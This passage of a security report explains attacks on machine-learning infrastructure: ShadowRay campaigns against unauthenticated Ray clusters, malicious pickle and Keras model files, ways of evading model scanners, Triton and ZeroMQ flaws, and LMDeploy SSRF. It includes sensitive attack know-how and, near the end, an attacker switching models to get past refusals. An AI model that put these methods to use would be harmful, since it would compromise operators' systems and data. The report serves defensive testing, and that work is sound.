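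The two sides agree on nearly all the facts. Lumelsky and Elbaz even write that the attackers "didn't need to exploit a vulnerability" and used Ray's features. The sides disagree about who should bear the consequences of a predictable mistake.

The CVE Program's distinction between insecure defaults and a user's own changes doesn't quite settle the question. The missing login was a default, but opening the dashboard to other machines usually requires a setting. The operator may have chosen that setting, or someone else may have included it in a container image or ready-made deployment file, where Saglam advises operators to look for it.

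Anyscale is right that a login can't replace a closed network, but Oligo has the better argument about the default, because a login is little trouble for careful operators and protects careless ones from total loss. Anyscale partly conceded this at the start and added a login two years later. According to Plushcap, its original response accepted that a login could be useful as an extra layer and promised one in a later release.

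### Scanning for a flaw that has no patch

Whether the missing login counts as a vulnerability matters in practice because many organisations use a scanner to match installed versions to CVEs, then install the fixed versions. This routine fails for CVE-2023-48022 because, as Lumelsky and Elbaz note, there is no particular version to upgrade to.

OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* entry lists only two affected versions, 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the same two that the official description names. A scanner that relies on this list would pass every later version, although Ray went on running jobs without a login by default for years. An operator who upgraded from 2.8.0 to 2.9.0 would have seen the scanner's alert disappear but remained just as exposed. If the database listed every version instead, the alert would stay on after each upgrade and staff would probably learn to ignore it.

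Oligo Security calls this a "shadow vulnerability", one that attackers can use but static scans miss. These scans examine code or installed packages without contacting the running service. Protect AI likewise found that many professional scanners had no check for the Ray flaws.

Tenable, which makes the Nessus scanner, released a check for CVE-2023-48022 in April 2024. *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (Tenable, 2024) describes the check as remote, meaning that it contacts the dashboard over the network. The recommended remedy is to review the security boundary and add layers of defence, which is more work than installing an update and harder to mark as finished.

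After Oligo reported the attacks, Anyscale released a tool that tests for exposure directly. A script on the cluster contacts an outside server, which reports whether it can reach Ray's ports, and the script prints "OK" or a warning. This is more useful than a version number, but an "OK" means only that the outside server couldn't reach the ports. A colleague's infected laptop or another server in the same network might still have access. To check, a tester has to send a harmless job from each of those places, without credentials, and see whether Ray runs it.

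### The first ShadowRay campaign

In March 2024, Oligo disclosed a series of break-ins that it named ShadowRay and describes as the first known attack campaign against AI workloads. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers, while SecurityWeek reported hundreds of clusters. Both figures can be correct, since a cluster contains several servers.

The attackers took database passwords, SSH keys and password hashes (scrambled passwords that a thief can try to crack). They also took tokens, the keys that programs use to identify themselves, for OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. Some clusters exposed tokens for the messaging service Slack and access to Kubernetes, software for managing containers. Many machines also kept a history of typed commands. Oligo warns that these histories could show an intruder what the machine was for and reveal any secrets typed in them.

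Most of the compromised clusters also had cryptocurrency miners and reverse shells on them. A reverse shell is a connection that the victim's machine opens to the attacker, who can then run commands on that machine. Because the connection starts from the inside, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic does not stop it.

Oligo says that some machines had been compromised for at least seven months. The earliest miner it noticed dated from 21 February 2024, but an address connected with that miner had accepted connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023. Oligo may have based its estimate on the September date, which is roughly seven months before its report, though an open port is weaker evidence of a break-in than an installed miner. If the September date is right, attackers were using Ray's job interface about two months before the CVE existed.

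### ShadowRay 2.0

In early November 2025, Oligo found another campaign that exploited the same lack of a login. Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute it to different attackers, who called themselves IronErn440, and think it may have begun in September 2024.

To find clusters that would run their jobs, the attackers sent a tiny job to large numbers of addresses. The job only made the machine contact a web address that the attackers were monitoring, provided by a free callback service that security testers also use for legitimate work. Contact from a server showed that it had run the job. This method gives few false positives, because a honeypot or protected server that answers on Ray's port doesn't contact the web address unless it runs the command.

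Next the attackers sent jobs that checked the machine's capacity and looked for cloud credentials. Some of their code ran only on machines with at least four processors, and they later raised that minimum to eight. When a job failed, Ray displayed the error message on the dashboard, as it does for any user debugging a script, and this helped the attackers correct their code.

To spread through a cluster, the attackers asked Ray for a list of its working nodes and then submitted a function pinned to each one. They needed no further flaw or stolen password, because Ray's scheduler normally delivers functions to nodes. This would have been hard to detect through network monitoring, because the traffic looked like that of any other distributed job.

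The attackers installed a miner on each node and gave it the name of an ordinary system process. They set the node to download their latest script every 15 minutes, which restored the miner if someone removed it. Other scripts killed rival miners and blocked the addresses those miners reported to. The attackers also opened reverse shells on some machines, one of which stayed open for 22 hours.

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the miner took only about 60% of the processors to avoid attention, yet they also saw machines running at 99% or 100%. Most likely, the attackers took 60% of a cluster's machines and ran those at full load. On one cluster with more than a thousand nodes, 60% of the machines were at full load. Renting that cluster would cost over $3 million a year.

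GPU use was harder to check. On one machine, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use while a hidden miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory, because the miner ran as a separate process that Ray did not count. An operator would have had to compare the dashboard with the graphics card's own figures to notice.

The evidence of theft is more mixed. Lumelsky and Elbaz state that the attackers copied MySQL credentials, including root access to a database that a live application used. For other valuable material, they show only that theft was possible. For example, one server was attached to a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets, but they don't report that anyone copied it. They give no total number of victims for this campaign.

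Compromised clusters also sent the callback job to other Ray servers to find more victims. The attackers used some machines for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a target until it stops responding. They aimed the attacks at a port that mining pools commonly use, so the targets may have been competitors.

The attackers hosted their scripts on GitLab, where Oligo could watch them make edits from day to day. GitLab removed the account on 5 November after Oligo reported it. By 10 November, the attackers had opened a repository on GitHub, and they soon ranked first among more than 100 miners in a new mining pool. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and the attackers had another within two hours. Removing the scripts interrupted the updates but left the clusters open, so the attackers could send a new job with a new download address.

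Lumelsky and Elbaz also think that a language model wrote much of the code, because it was full of tidy explanations and needless status messages. They may be right, but style is weak evidence of authorship. The attack didn't require a model, since it relied mainly on the missing login.

### An attack through the developer's browser

Ray's closed-network argument holds only if an attacker outside the network can't send requests from inside it. CVE-2025-62593 let attackers do that through a victim's web browser.

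Ray's developers anticipated that a malicious web page might try to send a job to a copy of Ray on the visitor's laptop, so they made Ray refuse job requests that appeared to come from a browser. Ray judged this by the User-Agent header, in which the sending software identifies itself. All common browsers begin that header with "Mozilla". OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) reproduces the code, including a comment in which the developers call the check "very weak" but assume that a script on a web page cannot change the header.

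The web standard allows scripts to change the User-Agent header. Firefox and Safari follow it, but Chrome does not, so the attack worked only in the first two. A tester who tried it in Chrome would have wrongly concluded that Ray's check was sound.

Besides changing the header, the attacker has to get around the browser, which normally stops a page from one site from exchanging data freely with another. DNS rebinding makes this possible, as in the attack on a tracking server on the data scientist's own computer. A script in an advertisement she sees in Firefox can then send requests to the copy of Ray on her laptop. The script replaces "Mozilla" in the header with another word, so Ray treats the request as coming from an ordinary program and runs the attacker's command.

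The attack works even if she clicks nothing and doesn't expose Ray to any network. Saglam advises developers to let Ray listen only on the machine's own address. That keeps out other people on the office or home network, but it would not have stopped this attack, because her browser runs on the same machine. According to OSV, the browser can also pass the request to a Ray server elsewhere in a private company network. An advertisement on an employee's screen could therefore send a job to the bank's cluster even if the cluster is behind a well-configured firewall.

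OSV credits the idea of changing the header to a researcher at Oligo and the complete attack to Jonathan Leitschuh, then at the security company Socket. Leitschuh repeatedly got the attack to work on several home networks, though it sometimes took a few attempts. The advisory attributes the flaw to Ray's "longstanding decision" not to require a login for its job routes.

Version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, replaced the header check with controls based on where a browser request comes from. A tester would have found the flaw by sending a harmless job that had a different User-Agent but otherwise looked like a browser request, including an unfamiliar hostname. Ray should refuse such a job.

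However, according to Rapid7's entry on CVE-2026-27482, Ray's dashboard blocked browsers' POST and PUT requests, which usually send data, but not their DELETE requests, which remove something. A malicious web page could therefore delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers requests to models. This would not let the attacker run commands, but at the bank it could stop the scoring of card payments. Version 2.54.0 fixed the flaw. Testing the earlier repair with every request method on every route would have found it.

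Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet*, a study by the security company Bitsight, follows a network of hijacked devices whose operators tried 174 different exploits in under nine months. They added CVE-2025-62593, the Ray flaw, on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE was published, because demonstration code was already public. But they left "Mozilla" at the start of the User-Agent header, so Ray would have rejected every attempt. They were sending requests straight to servers without a browser, so they could have changed the header to almost anything else, and an exposed Ray server with no login would have run the job.

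CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its KEV catalog on 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* treats the listing as confirmation of real attacks, and Saglam accepts the listing as accurate but describes no attacks. CISA also counts failed attempts, so the listing doesn't show that anyone has taken over a developer's laptop through this flaw. RondoDox's broken requests might have been enough for CISA to list it.

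Saglam tells users of older versions that upgrading is "the entire remediation", which is correct for the browser flaw but dangerous to assume for Ray as a whole. An exposed cluster upgraded to 2.52.0 would still run a stranger's job unless the operator had also turned on the new login.

### Tokens, from option to default

The login in version 2.52.0 is a token, a long secret that every node and user of the cluster must have. Ray rejects any request whose token differs from the one the cluster started with. This also defeats DNS rebinding, because the dashboard keeps the token in a browser cookie, and a browser sends a cookie only to the hostname that set it. The attacker's page has a different hostname, so its requests arrive without the token.

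The day after the release, the choice to make the check optional received its own identifier, CVE-2025-34351. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, classed it as an insecure default and credited Leitschuh. Tenable's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) lists scores of 9.8 and 9.3 on two versions of the CVSS scale.

This is essentially the same problem as CVE-2023-48022, because anyone who can reach the interface can run code. Anyscale dismissed the 2023 report as irrelevant, according to the note on that record, but the note on the 2025 record says the company plans to turn tokens on by default and recommends using them in the meantime.

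The new CVE did not make version checks much more reliable. GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) lists every version up to 2.52.0 as affected and, in May 2026, still listed no solution. A scanner using that range would report version 2.53.0 as unaffected, even though it had the same default. Saglam confirms that tokens were still optional in August 2026.

Token authentication has since become the default for some clusters. According to Ray's guide to token authentication, version 2.59 turns it on for clusters that a Python script starts on its own machine, and creates a token if there is none. A head node started from the command line uses a token only if it finds one. Otherwise it prints a warning and starts without a login. New containers often have no token file, so a head node in one may start without a login, and the warning in its log is easy to miss.

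Version 2.61 removes the exception and extends the default to clusters of many machines. According to Ray's description, a head node won't start without a token, and operators who don't want a login must turn it off on every node. If they do, Ray logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it, much like the claim in the disputed 2023 CVE. In mid-November 2026, Ray's guide still included instructions to distribute tokens before moving to 2.61, so most large clusters then probably had a login only if someone had added it.

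| Ray version | Token check if the operator changes nothing | Browser requests that Ray tries to block |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | None available | POST and PUT, judged by the User-Agent header |
| 2.52.0 and 2.53.0 | Off | POST and PUT, judged by origin |
| From 2.54.0 | Off | DELETE as well |
| From 2.59 | On for clusters started by a local script; on for a head node only if a token exists | As in 2.54.0 |
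| From 2.61 | On for all clusters | As in 2.54.0 |

Token authentication has limits even when it is enabled. The token travels unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so someone who can watch the network can copy it. The token never expires, so a copy works until the operator restarts the cluster with a new one.

Ray's developers could also leave a route unprotected by accident. Ray's design guide, *Token Authentication*, explains that most internal connections get the token check automatically, but developers must add it by hand to each new web service. MLflow's unprotected FastAPI routes came from a similar arrangement, and the same test of every route would catch a forgotten check in Ray.

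The token also doesn't distinguish between users. Everyone who holds it can submit any job, and a job that runs under the same account as Ray can read the token file on its node. If the bank's fraud and marketing teams share a cluster, each can reach the other's data with or without tokens. To isolate the teams from each other, the bank needs two clusters, as Ray's maintainers have always advised.

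## Model files and notebooks: code that runs on loading

Many model files contain instructions that run on the computer that opens them. People who load a model usually think of it as data, unlike a job they submit to Ray, which they know is code.

### How a pickled model runs code

Suppose the bank's data scientist trains her fraud model with scikit-learn, a popular Python library, and saves it with pickle. The model is a Python object made up of settings, learned numbers and other objects. Pickle saves it as a list of steps for rebuilding it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Python follows these steps in order when it loads the file. Most steps create or arrange ordinary values such as numbers and text. Others import a function or class by name, call it with arguments from the file, or change an existing object.

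The import and call steps let pickle rebuild almost any Python object, but they also make it unsafe because whoever wrote the file chose the functions and their arguments. An attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command. Python runs the command during loading, before the program has a model to inspect. The remaining steps can still build a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

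Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Users can't always recognize a pickle by its file name, because PyTorch and other libraries often pack it inside an archive.

Safer formats leave out the import and call steps. A Safetensors file contains only tensors (grids of numbers, such as a model's weights) and metadata such as their names and dimensions. The loader copies the numbers into memory. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loader, but can't simply write a function call into the file.

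However, the user needs code that defines the model's layers as well as the weights, and running that code is still a risk if it comes from the same stranger. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about PyTorch's "weights only" setting, which reads pickle files but accepts only tensors and a few basic types. The paper considers ONNX, a format that builds models from a fixed set of mathematical operations, less exposed to attack, but ONNX suits running a model better than training it further.

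### Replacing a model in the registry

In June 2024, the security company HiddenLayer published nine CVEs, CVE-2024-37052 to CVE-2024-37060, about how MLflow loads pickles. According to its *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2024), eight of them concern functions that load models, including scikit-learn, PyTorch, TensorFlow and LightGBM models and those in PyFunc, MLflow's general format for Python models. Each function unpickled the stored file without checking what it would run. The ninth concerns a saved results page in MLflow's project templates.

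The attacker's code runs on the machine that fetches the model, such as a colleague's laptop or the inference server, not on the tracking server. HiddenLayer scored each flaw 8.8, partly because the attack requires a user to load the model. At the bank, a server that fetches the latest model every night would meet that condition in normal operation.

0xdf (2026), in *HTB*, attacks a practice machine that hosts a fictional recruitment site, which scores job applications with a model. The site's MLflow server requires a login but accepts example credentials from MLflow's documentation. 0xdf uses MLflow's file interface to overwrite the stored model with a pickle that contains a command. The next time the site scores an application, it loads the replacement and runs the command, which lets 0xdf control the machine through the site's account. An unrelated mistake in an administrative script then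 gives 0xdf full control.

Overwriting a file is harder to notice than registering a new model, because the registry can keep showing the same version number. If the bank's risk team has approved version 12, that approval doesn't cover a file that someone later puts in its place. To detect a replacement, the bank can record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, when it approves the model. The inference server can then refuse any file with a different hash. The bank has to keep the hashes where people with write access to the model store can't change them.

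Averlon's *CVE-2026-2651* describes a missing permission check on the routes that MLflow uses to upload large files in pieces. When the server handled file transfers, users could overwrite other users' files, possibly including models, without an administrator's password. MLflow 3.10.0 fixed this. To check for the flaw, a tester can log in to the staging copy with an ordinary account and try to replace another user's model through every upload route.

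The damage a malicious model can do depends on how well the serving platform isolates its models from one another. JFrog ran malicious models on KServe and Seldon Core. On KServe, the code couldn't reach other models or datasets without exploiting another flaw. Seldon Core kept all its models in one container, so a malicious model could copy or alter the others.

### MLflow's switch for refusing model code

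HiddenLayer reported the flaws to MLflow's developers in December 2023, received an acknowledgement in late February and published them in June 2024 without naming a fixed version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1651* (2026) lists 2.14.1 as the last version affected by the PyFunc flaw, but MLflow's current guide, *Pickle-Free Model format*, says that MLflow still loads models that run code unless the operator forbids it. A version check can therefore miss the problem, as it can with Ray's missing login.

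MLflow 3.18.0 added a setting that blocks loading of models that run their own code. It covers pickles, models that come with Python files, and everything loaded through PyFunc, because a PyFunc model specifies the Python module that loads it. The PyFunc restriction will be awkward for many operators because MLflow's own serving command uses PyFunc and can't serve models with the setting on. Operators instead have to write a service that uses a loader for the particular type of model.

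An older MLflow setting blocks only pickles. According to *WS-2026-0057* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, MLflow versions before 3.15.0 ignored this setting when loading models from the statistics library statsmodels. A tester could have found this by saving a harmless pickled model of each supported type, turning the setting on and checking that none of them loaded.

MLflow skips most of these checks when it runs on Databricks. The stated reason is that the storage there protects models from unauthorised changes. This is reasonable where only trusted people can write to the store, but protected storage doesn't help someone who knowingly loads a stranger's model. An operator who runs MLflow without a login and leaves the new setting off has neither the storage protection nor the checks.

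### Keras's safe mode

Some formats avoid pickle but still store a complete model, including its structure. Digregorio and colleagues studied whether such formats are as safe as claimed. They reviewed the documentation of five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model-sharing sites (Hugging Face Hub, Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub). They then examined the code of Keras and of Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Both store the model's structure as JSON, a plain text format, and both were advertised as protecting against malicious files. They found six new flaws, three in each, all of which let an attacker's code run during loading.

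Keras has a "safe mode", on by default, that is meant to block layers containing arbitrary Python code. The first flaw, CVE-2025-1550, let an attacker run code without using such layers. The JSON text names the class of each layer, and Keras would import and call any function named there, including one that starts a program. Version 3.9 limited imports to a list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.

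The trusted modules contained functions an attacker could use. A model could call one internal Keras function to turn safe mode off, then another to load a second, malicious model (CVE-2025-9906). A related vulnerability, CVE-2025-8747, involves using Keras functions to download files. Keras's developers responded by limiting the kinds of object a model could reference and blocking several internal functions.

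The last Keras flaw, CVE-2025-9905, was simpler to exploit. If a user loaded a model in the older HDF5 format with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting without a warning. Google's security team declined to fix this and told the researchers it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, but Keras's developers fixed it in version 3.11.3. Testing safe mode with a model containing harmless code, in every format Keras accepts, would have caught the flaw.

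Two of the Skops flaws arose because Skops asked the user to approve one name in the file but used a different one when it rebuilt the model. The third arose because a tool that writes descriptions of models switched to a pickle-based loader, without warning, if the file wasn't in the Skops format. Version 0.13.0 includes fixes for all three. An earlier Skops page described its functions as preventing arbitrary code from running, but Skops now advises users to load files only from sources they trust. MLflow still recommends the format for scikit-learn models because it "avoids arbitrary code execution". Skops is a better choice than pickle, but its past flaws are a reason not to treat that protection as guaranteed.

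Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models. Their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to eight. Many of them seem to have trusted the feature more than it deserved because it was called "safe mode". The sample is small and came partly from social media, so the figures may not hold for other practitioners.

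### Python files that come with a model

Loading a model can run code on the user's machine even if its weights are stored in Safetensors. New kinds of model often have layers that the standard libraries don't include, so their creators publish Python files alongside the weights. If the user sets the trust_remote_code flag in Hugging Face's Transformers library, the library downloads these files and runs them with the user's access rights.

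Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, looked for such code on five platforms. They counted repositories that had a custom-code tag or contained files with certain names, so their totals may include some models that load without the extra code. They then found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run during loading, and searched those for risky patterns with several code analysers. The table includes results from one analyser, Semgrep.

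| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Share of these flagged by Semgrep | Platform's checks on uploads, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 4.6% | Automated scans |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 4.5% | No documented scans |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 15.9% | No documented scans |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 12.5% | Review by maintainers |
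| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 38.5% | No documented scans |

Most of Semgrep's security findings were about unsafe deserialization, so some of this code may load more pickles once it runs. The percentages for the two smallest platforms are based on two and ten repositories. Another analyser, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings there were assert statements, a routine programming check that seldom matters for security.

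Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the whole ecosystem is exposed. The number of repositories is better evidence for this than the analysers' findings, because an attacker can put harmful code in any file that runs on loading, however well written the rest of the file is. The study did not find large numbers of malicious models. Its malware search matched 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but more than four-fifths of the matches were for a signature that identifies a 3D drawing format.

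None of the five platforms fully isolates custom code when it runs. Many users also misunderstand the flag. In the roughly 600 online discussions studied, a common mistake was to think that it only allowed the library to load metadata. Users who need custom code can reduce the risk by reading it and loading only the exact revision they reviewed. Otherwise, someone who takes over the publisher's account can change the code that runs next time.

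### Scripts in notebook output

A data scientist can also run an attacker's code by displaying a result. JFrog found an example in MLflow recipes, text files that set out the steps of a machine-learning project. Although the file format contains only data, when someone ran a recipe in a Jupyter notebook, MLflow put text from it into the output without filtering it (CVE-2024-27132). If the text contained a script, the browser ran it.

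On most websites, script injection lets an attacker's script act only within the site. That limit applied to the script hidden in an MLflow model description file, recorded in Vulners' *CVE-2026-33865 Stored XSS via unsafe YAML parsing in MLflow*. A script in a Jupyter notebook can do much more because Jupyter doesn't isolate a cell's output from the page around it, and that page can run Python. JFrog's demonstration script added a cell to the notebook and filled it with Python code, which then ran on the notebook server as if the data scientist had typed it.

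An attacker without access to the notebook server could publish a recipe for others to use, or alter one as the data scientist downloads it over an insecure connection. The server's login doesn't prevent this because the data scientist has already logged in.

JFrog therefore advises treating every script injection flaw in a machine-learning library as possible code execution. It also released XSSGuard, an extension that isolates output from the rest of the notebook page. A tester can check a library by giving it input that contains harmless web-page code and displaying the result in a notebook. The code should appear as plain text.

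### What model-file scanners inspect

A model-file scanner reads a model without loading it and looks for instructions that could run code. PyPI's *ModelScan* describes one such tool, which covers several file formats. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) introduces another, and Hugging Face uses a third, PickleScan. ModelScan checks the functions that a pickle imports against a list of functions known to be dangerous, Fickling accepts only those on a list of functions known to be safe, and PickleScan combines the two methods.

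A function's name often doesn't show what it is being used for. Ultralytics YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, uses Python's standard `getattr` function to look up part of an object by name, but an attacker can use the same function to reach something dangerous. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand 21 models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, most of them YOLO models, and judged them all harmless, although all three scanners flagged every one.

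A scanner may also fail to reach a verdict. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested ModelScan, Fickling and a fourth scanner, ModelAudit, on files they had built. They grouped variants of the same file together, which gave 70 malicious and 65 harmless groups.

| Scanner | Harmless real models flagged, Qin and colleagues | Groups with a verdict, Lan and colleagues | Harmless groups flagged, of those with a verdict |
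|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.2% | 67 of 135 | 0 of 45 |
| PickleScan | 25.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fickling | 99.6% | 110 of 135 | 50 of 50 |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | 135 of 135 | 60 of 65 |

ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it gave none for 48 of the 70 malicious groups. An automated pipeline that treats an unfinished scan as a pass will let those files through. ModelAudit flagged all 70 malicious groups but also nearly every harmless one. Lan and colleagues point out that many of these harmless files contained features that could run code, so an operator who wants to ban such features might welcome the warnings. An operator who needs to use pickles would probably start to ignore them.

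Attackers can also exploit differences between a scanner and the software that loads the model. Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on seven files packed in ways that machine-learning libraries could open, and all three failed to scan any of them. They also built two pickles that refer to a function by number. Earlier steps in each file change the table that Python uses to look up the number, so the number leads to a dangerous function that wouldn't appear in a list of direct imports. ModelScan scanned both pickles and reported nothing. PickleScan flagged them, but only because it didn't recognise the import that gave access to the table.

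Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, opens the file with the real library, follows the pickle's steps without running the dangerous ones, and uses a language model to check whether the result looks malicious. It caught all 92 malicious models in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. It did much better than the other scanners, but the researchers chose the collection and included attacks that they had designed DITTO to catch.

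Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows the most severe result. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their attacks with the site's permission, it labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format. PickleScan also reported that a malicious pickle was "not a pickle" when its name ended in .skops. These tools also don't cover the Python files that come with a model. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on their repositories, and the tools reported nothing in the code that runs on loading.

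Scanning the model only on upload would not have protected the recruitment site in 0xdf's exercise, even with a perfect file scanner, because the attacker replaced the model later. File scanners also don't contact the server that stores the model, so they can't detect a password copied from the documentation or a missing permission check. Network scanners contact the server but don't normally open the models.

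To test both together, a tester can use an ordinary account to try to replace a model on the staging copy with a harmless one that writes a marker file when it loads, then request a prediction from the inference server. The registry should reject the replacement. The tester should then repeat the change from an administrator account to check whether the inference server loads a model that someone altered after approval.

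## Inference servers, gateways and GPU containers

An inference server that loads only approved models can still be attacked through the requests it answers. The bank can't close the server's port, because the payment system has to send it transactions all day.

### From an error message to control of Triton

Triton runs Python models through its Python backend, which consists of two programs. One passes each request to the other, called the stub, which loads and runs the model. They exchange data through shared memory, an area that both can read and write, because this is faster than copying. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains how an outsider without a login could get into that area and from there perhaps take over the server.

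The area's name contains a long random identifier, so an outsider is unlikely to guess it. But when a very large request made the backend run out of space, Triton returned an error message that included the full name.

Triton also has a public feature for sharing memory with callers. A program on the same machine can create a memory area, register it with Triton by name, and have Triton read a model's input from it or write the output to it. Triton did not check whether the registered area belonged to the caller, so an outsider could use the leaked name to register the backend's private area, then read and change its contents through ordinary requests.

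That private area holds the messages between the two programs and pointers, which tell a program where to find something in memory. According to Wiz, the attacker could then change a pointer so that the backend reads or writes elsewhere in memory, or insert a forged message for the backend to process. Wiz withheld the remaining steps and says only that the chain could "potentially" give complete control, so there is less public evidence for the last step than for the first two.

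Wiz calls the individual flaws "seemingly minor", and each looks harmless without the other. One reveals the name of a memory area, which is useless to an outsider who can't open it. The other lets them open the area, but this is hard without the name. CVSS normally scores each flaw separately, so a team that rushes only critical updates might well have left both for later. At the bank, someone who combined them could read payment details, copy the fraud model or make it return low scores for chosen cards.

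NVIDIA fixed the chain in version 25.07, released on 4 August 2025, less than three months after Wiz reported it. Operators who serve no Python models may also need the update, because several other backends partly rely on the Python backend. To check for this kind of chain, a tester can provoke errors on the staging server and search the replies for internal names. The tester can also try to register a memory area that belongs to another process, which Triton should refuse even if the tester knows the correct name.

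### What Semgrep flagged and what an engineer added

Version 25.07 also fixed two flaws (CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311) that an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits found in their first month there. The company's *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* describes how the engineer began with the code analyser Semgrep, which flagged several calls to a function that reserves memory on the stack, a program's small working area, without checking whether enough is left.

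Triton used the function to list the pieces in which it had stored a request. The engineer at first considered the finding theoretical because a typical request occupies one piece. However, the HTTP standard lets a caller split a request into any number of chunks, so a caller could make Triton store a request in a huge number of pieces by sending it in tiny chunks. Each six-byte chunk used 16 bytes of the stack, and a request of about three megabytes crashed a server with default settings.

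The engineer next wrote a program that tried different arrangements of chunks, recorded each crash and restarted the server, but it did not lead to a way of running commands. Both flaws still have a CVSS score of 9.8, which is for flaws that cause total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw that only lets an outsider stop a server would score 7.5. Trail of Bits considers remote code execution a realistic outcome and points to Wiz's chain, but Wiz used different flaws, so its success is little evidence that these two allow it.

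At least one of the flaws had been in Triton's code for more than five years. Semgrep could find the risky line, but its warning didn't show whether a caller controlled the amount of memory. The engineer worked that out by tracing the value back to the incoming request and thinking of an unusual way to send the request.

NVIDIA's fix allocates the memory on the heap, a much larger pool, and returns an error if there isn't enough. NVIDIA also added regression tests, which check each new version for the flaw. An operator can run a similar test from outside by sending a valid request in many small pieces to every route, then checking that the server still answers the next request.

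### One unsafe function in several inference engines

Large language models often run on several GPUs at once, and the processes that manage them have to exchange messages. Many inference engines use ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version includes a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Unpickling can run code contained in the message, so anyone who can send a message to this function can run code on the receiving machine.

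Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that researchers noticed this function in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, on connections that required no login, and then found nearly identical code in other engines. The table shows how developers had responded by November 2025.

| Software | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine the default |
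| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that the sender knows a shared key |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | None given | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None given | No fix |

Oligo Security attributes the spread to copied code. The evidence is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. For Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM, Oligo shows the same pattern but no similar attribution, so their developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

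Copied code is harder to track than a shared library. If several products include the same faulty library, its developers can fix it once, and a scanner can recognise it by name and version. A copied file has no name or version that a scanner would look up. vLLM's developers could fix vLLM, but their CVE gave SGLang's users no warning, and a scanner that matches products to CVEs would not have flagged SGLang.

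The repaired products may still be open to attack. The news site DigiconAsia notes that vLLM's older engine, V0, remains vulnerable, so the new default doesn't protect operators who have selected V0. NVIDIA's shared key blocks people who don't have it, but someone who steals it may still be able to send a harmful message.

Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet and believes that some belong to production inference servers. ZeroMQ has many other uses, so this figure doesn't show how many engines are vulnerable. A tester can check an installed engine by searching its source code for the unsafe function. On the staging copy, the tester can also list every port the engine opens, including those meant only for its own processes, and send each one a harmless pickle that writes a marker file if unpickled.

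### An attack on LMDeploy within a day

LMDeploy, an inference engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory, serves models that accept images as well as text. The server can fetch an image from a link that a caller sends. Before version 0.12.3, it did not check where the link led, which allowed SSRF (CVE-2026-33626). MLflow's first webhooks had the same flaw.

In *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the cloud security company Sysdig reports that the first attempt to exploit the LMDeploy flaw on its honeypot came 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published the flaw in its main advisory database on 21 April. The honeypot was a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy that Sysdig set up shortly after publication. Sysdig counts from then because advisories on individual projects' pages are hard to search, but LMDeploy's own page had carried this one since 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack.

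The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. The first used the image link to request credentials from the cloud metadata service. Later ones tried common database ports on the server's own machine and a callback site that would reveal whether the server could reach the internet. The attacker also fetched LMDeploy's list of routes and tried one, open without a login by default, that disconnects parts of a cluster from each other.

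During the session, the attacker switched between two models. Sysdig suggests the attacker did this because some models refuse suspicious requests. A refusal would have made little difference, since the server fetches the image before the model sees it.

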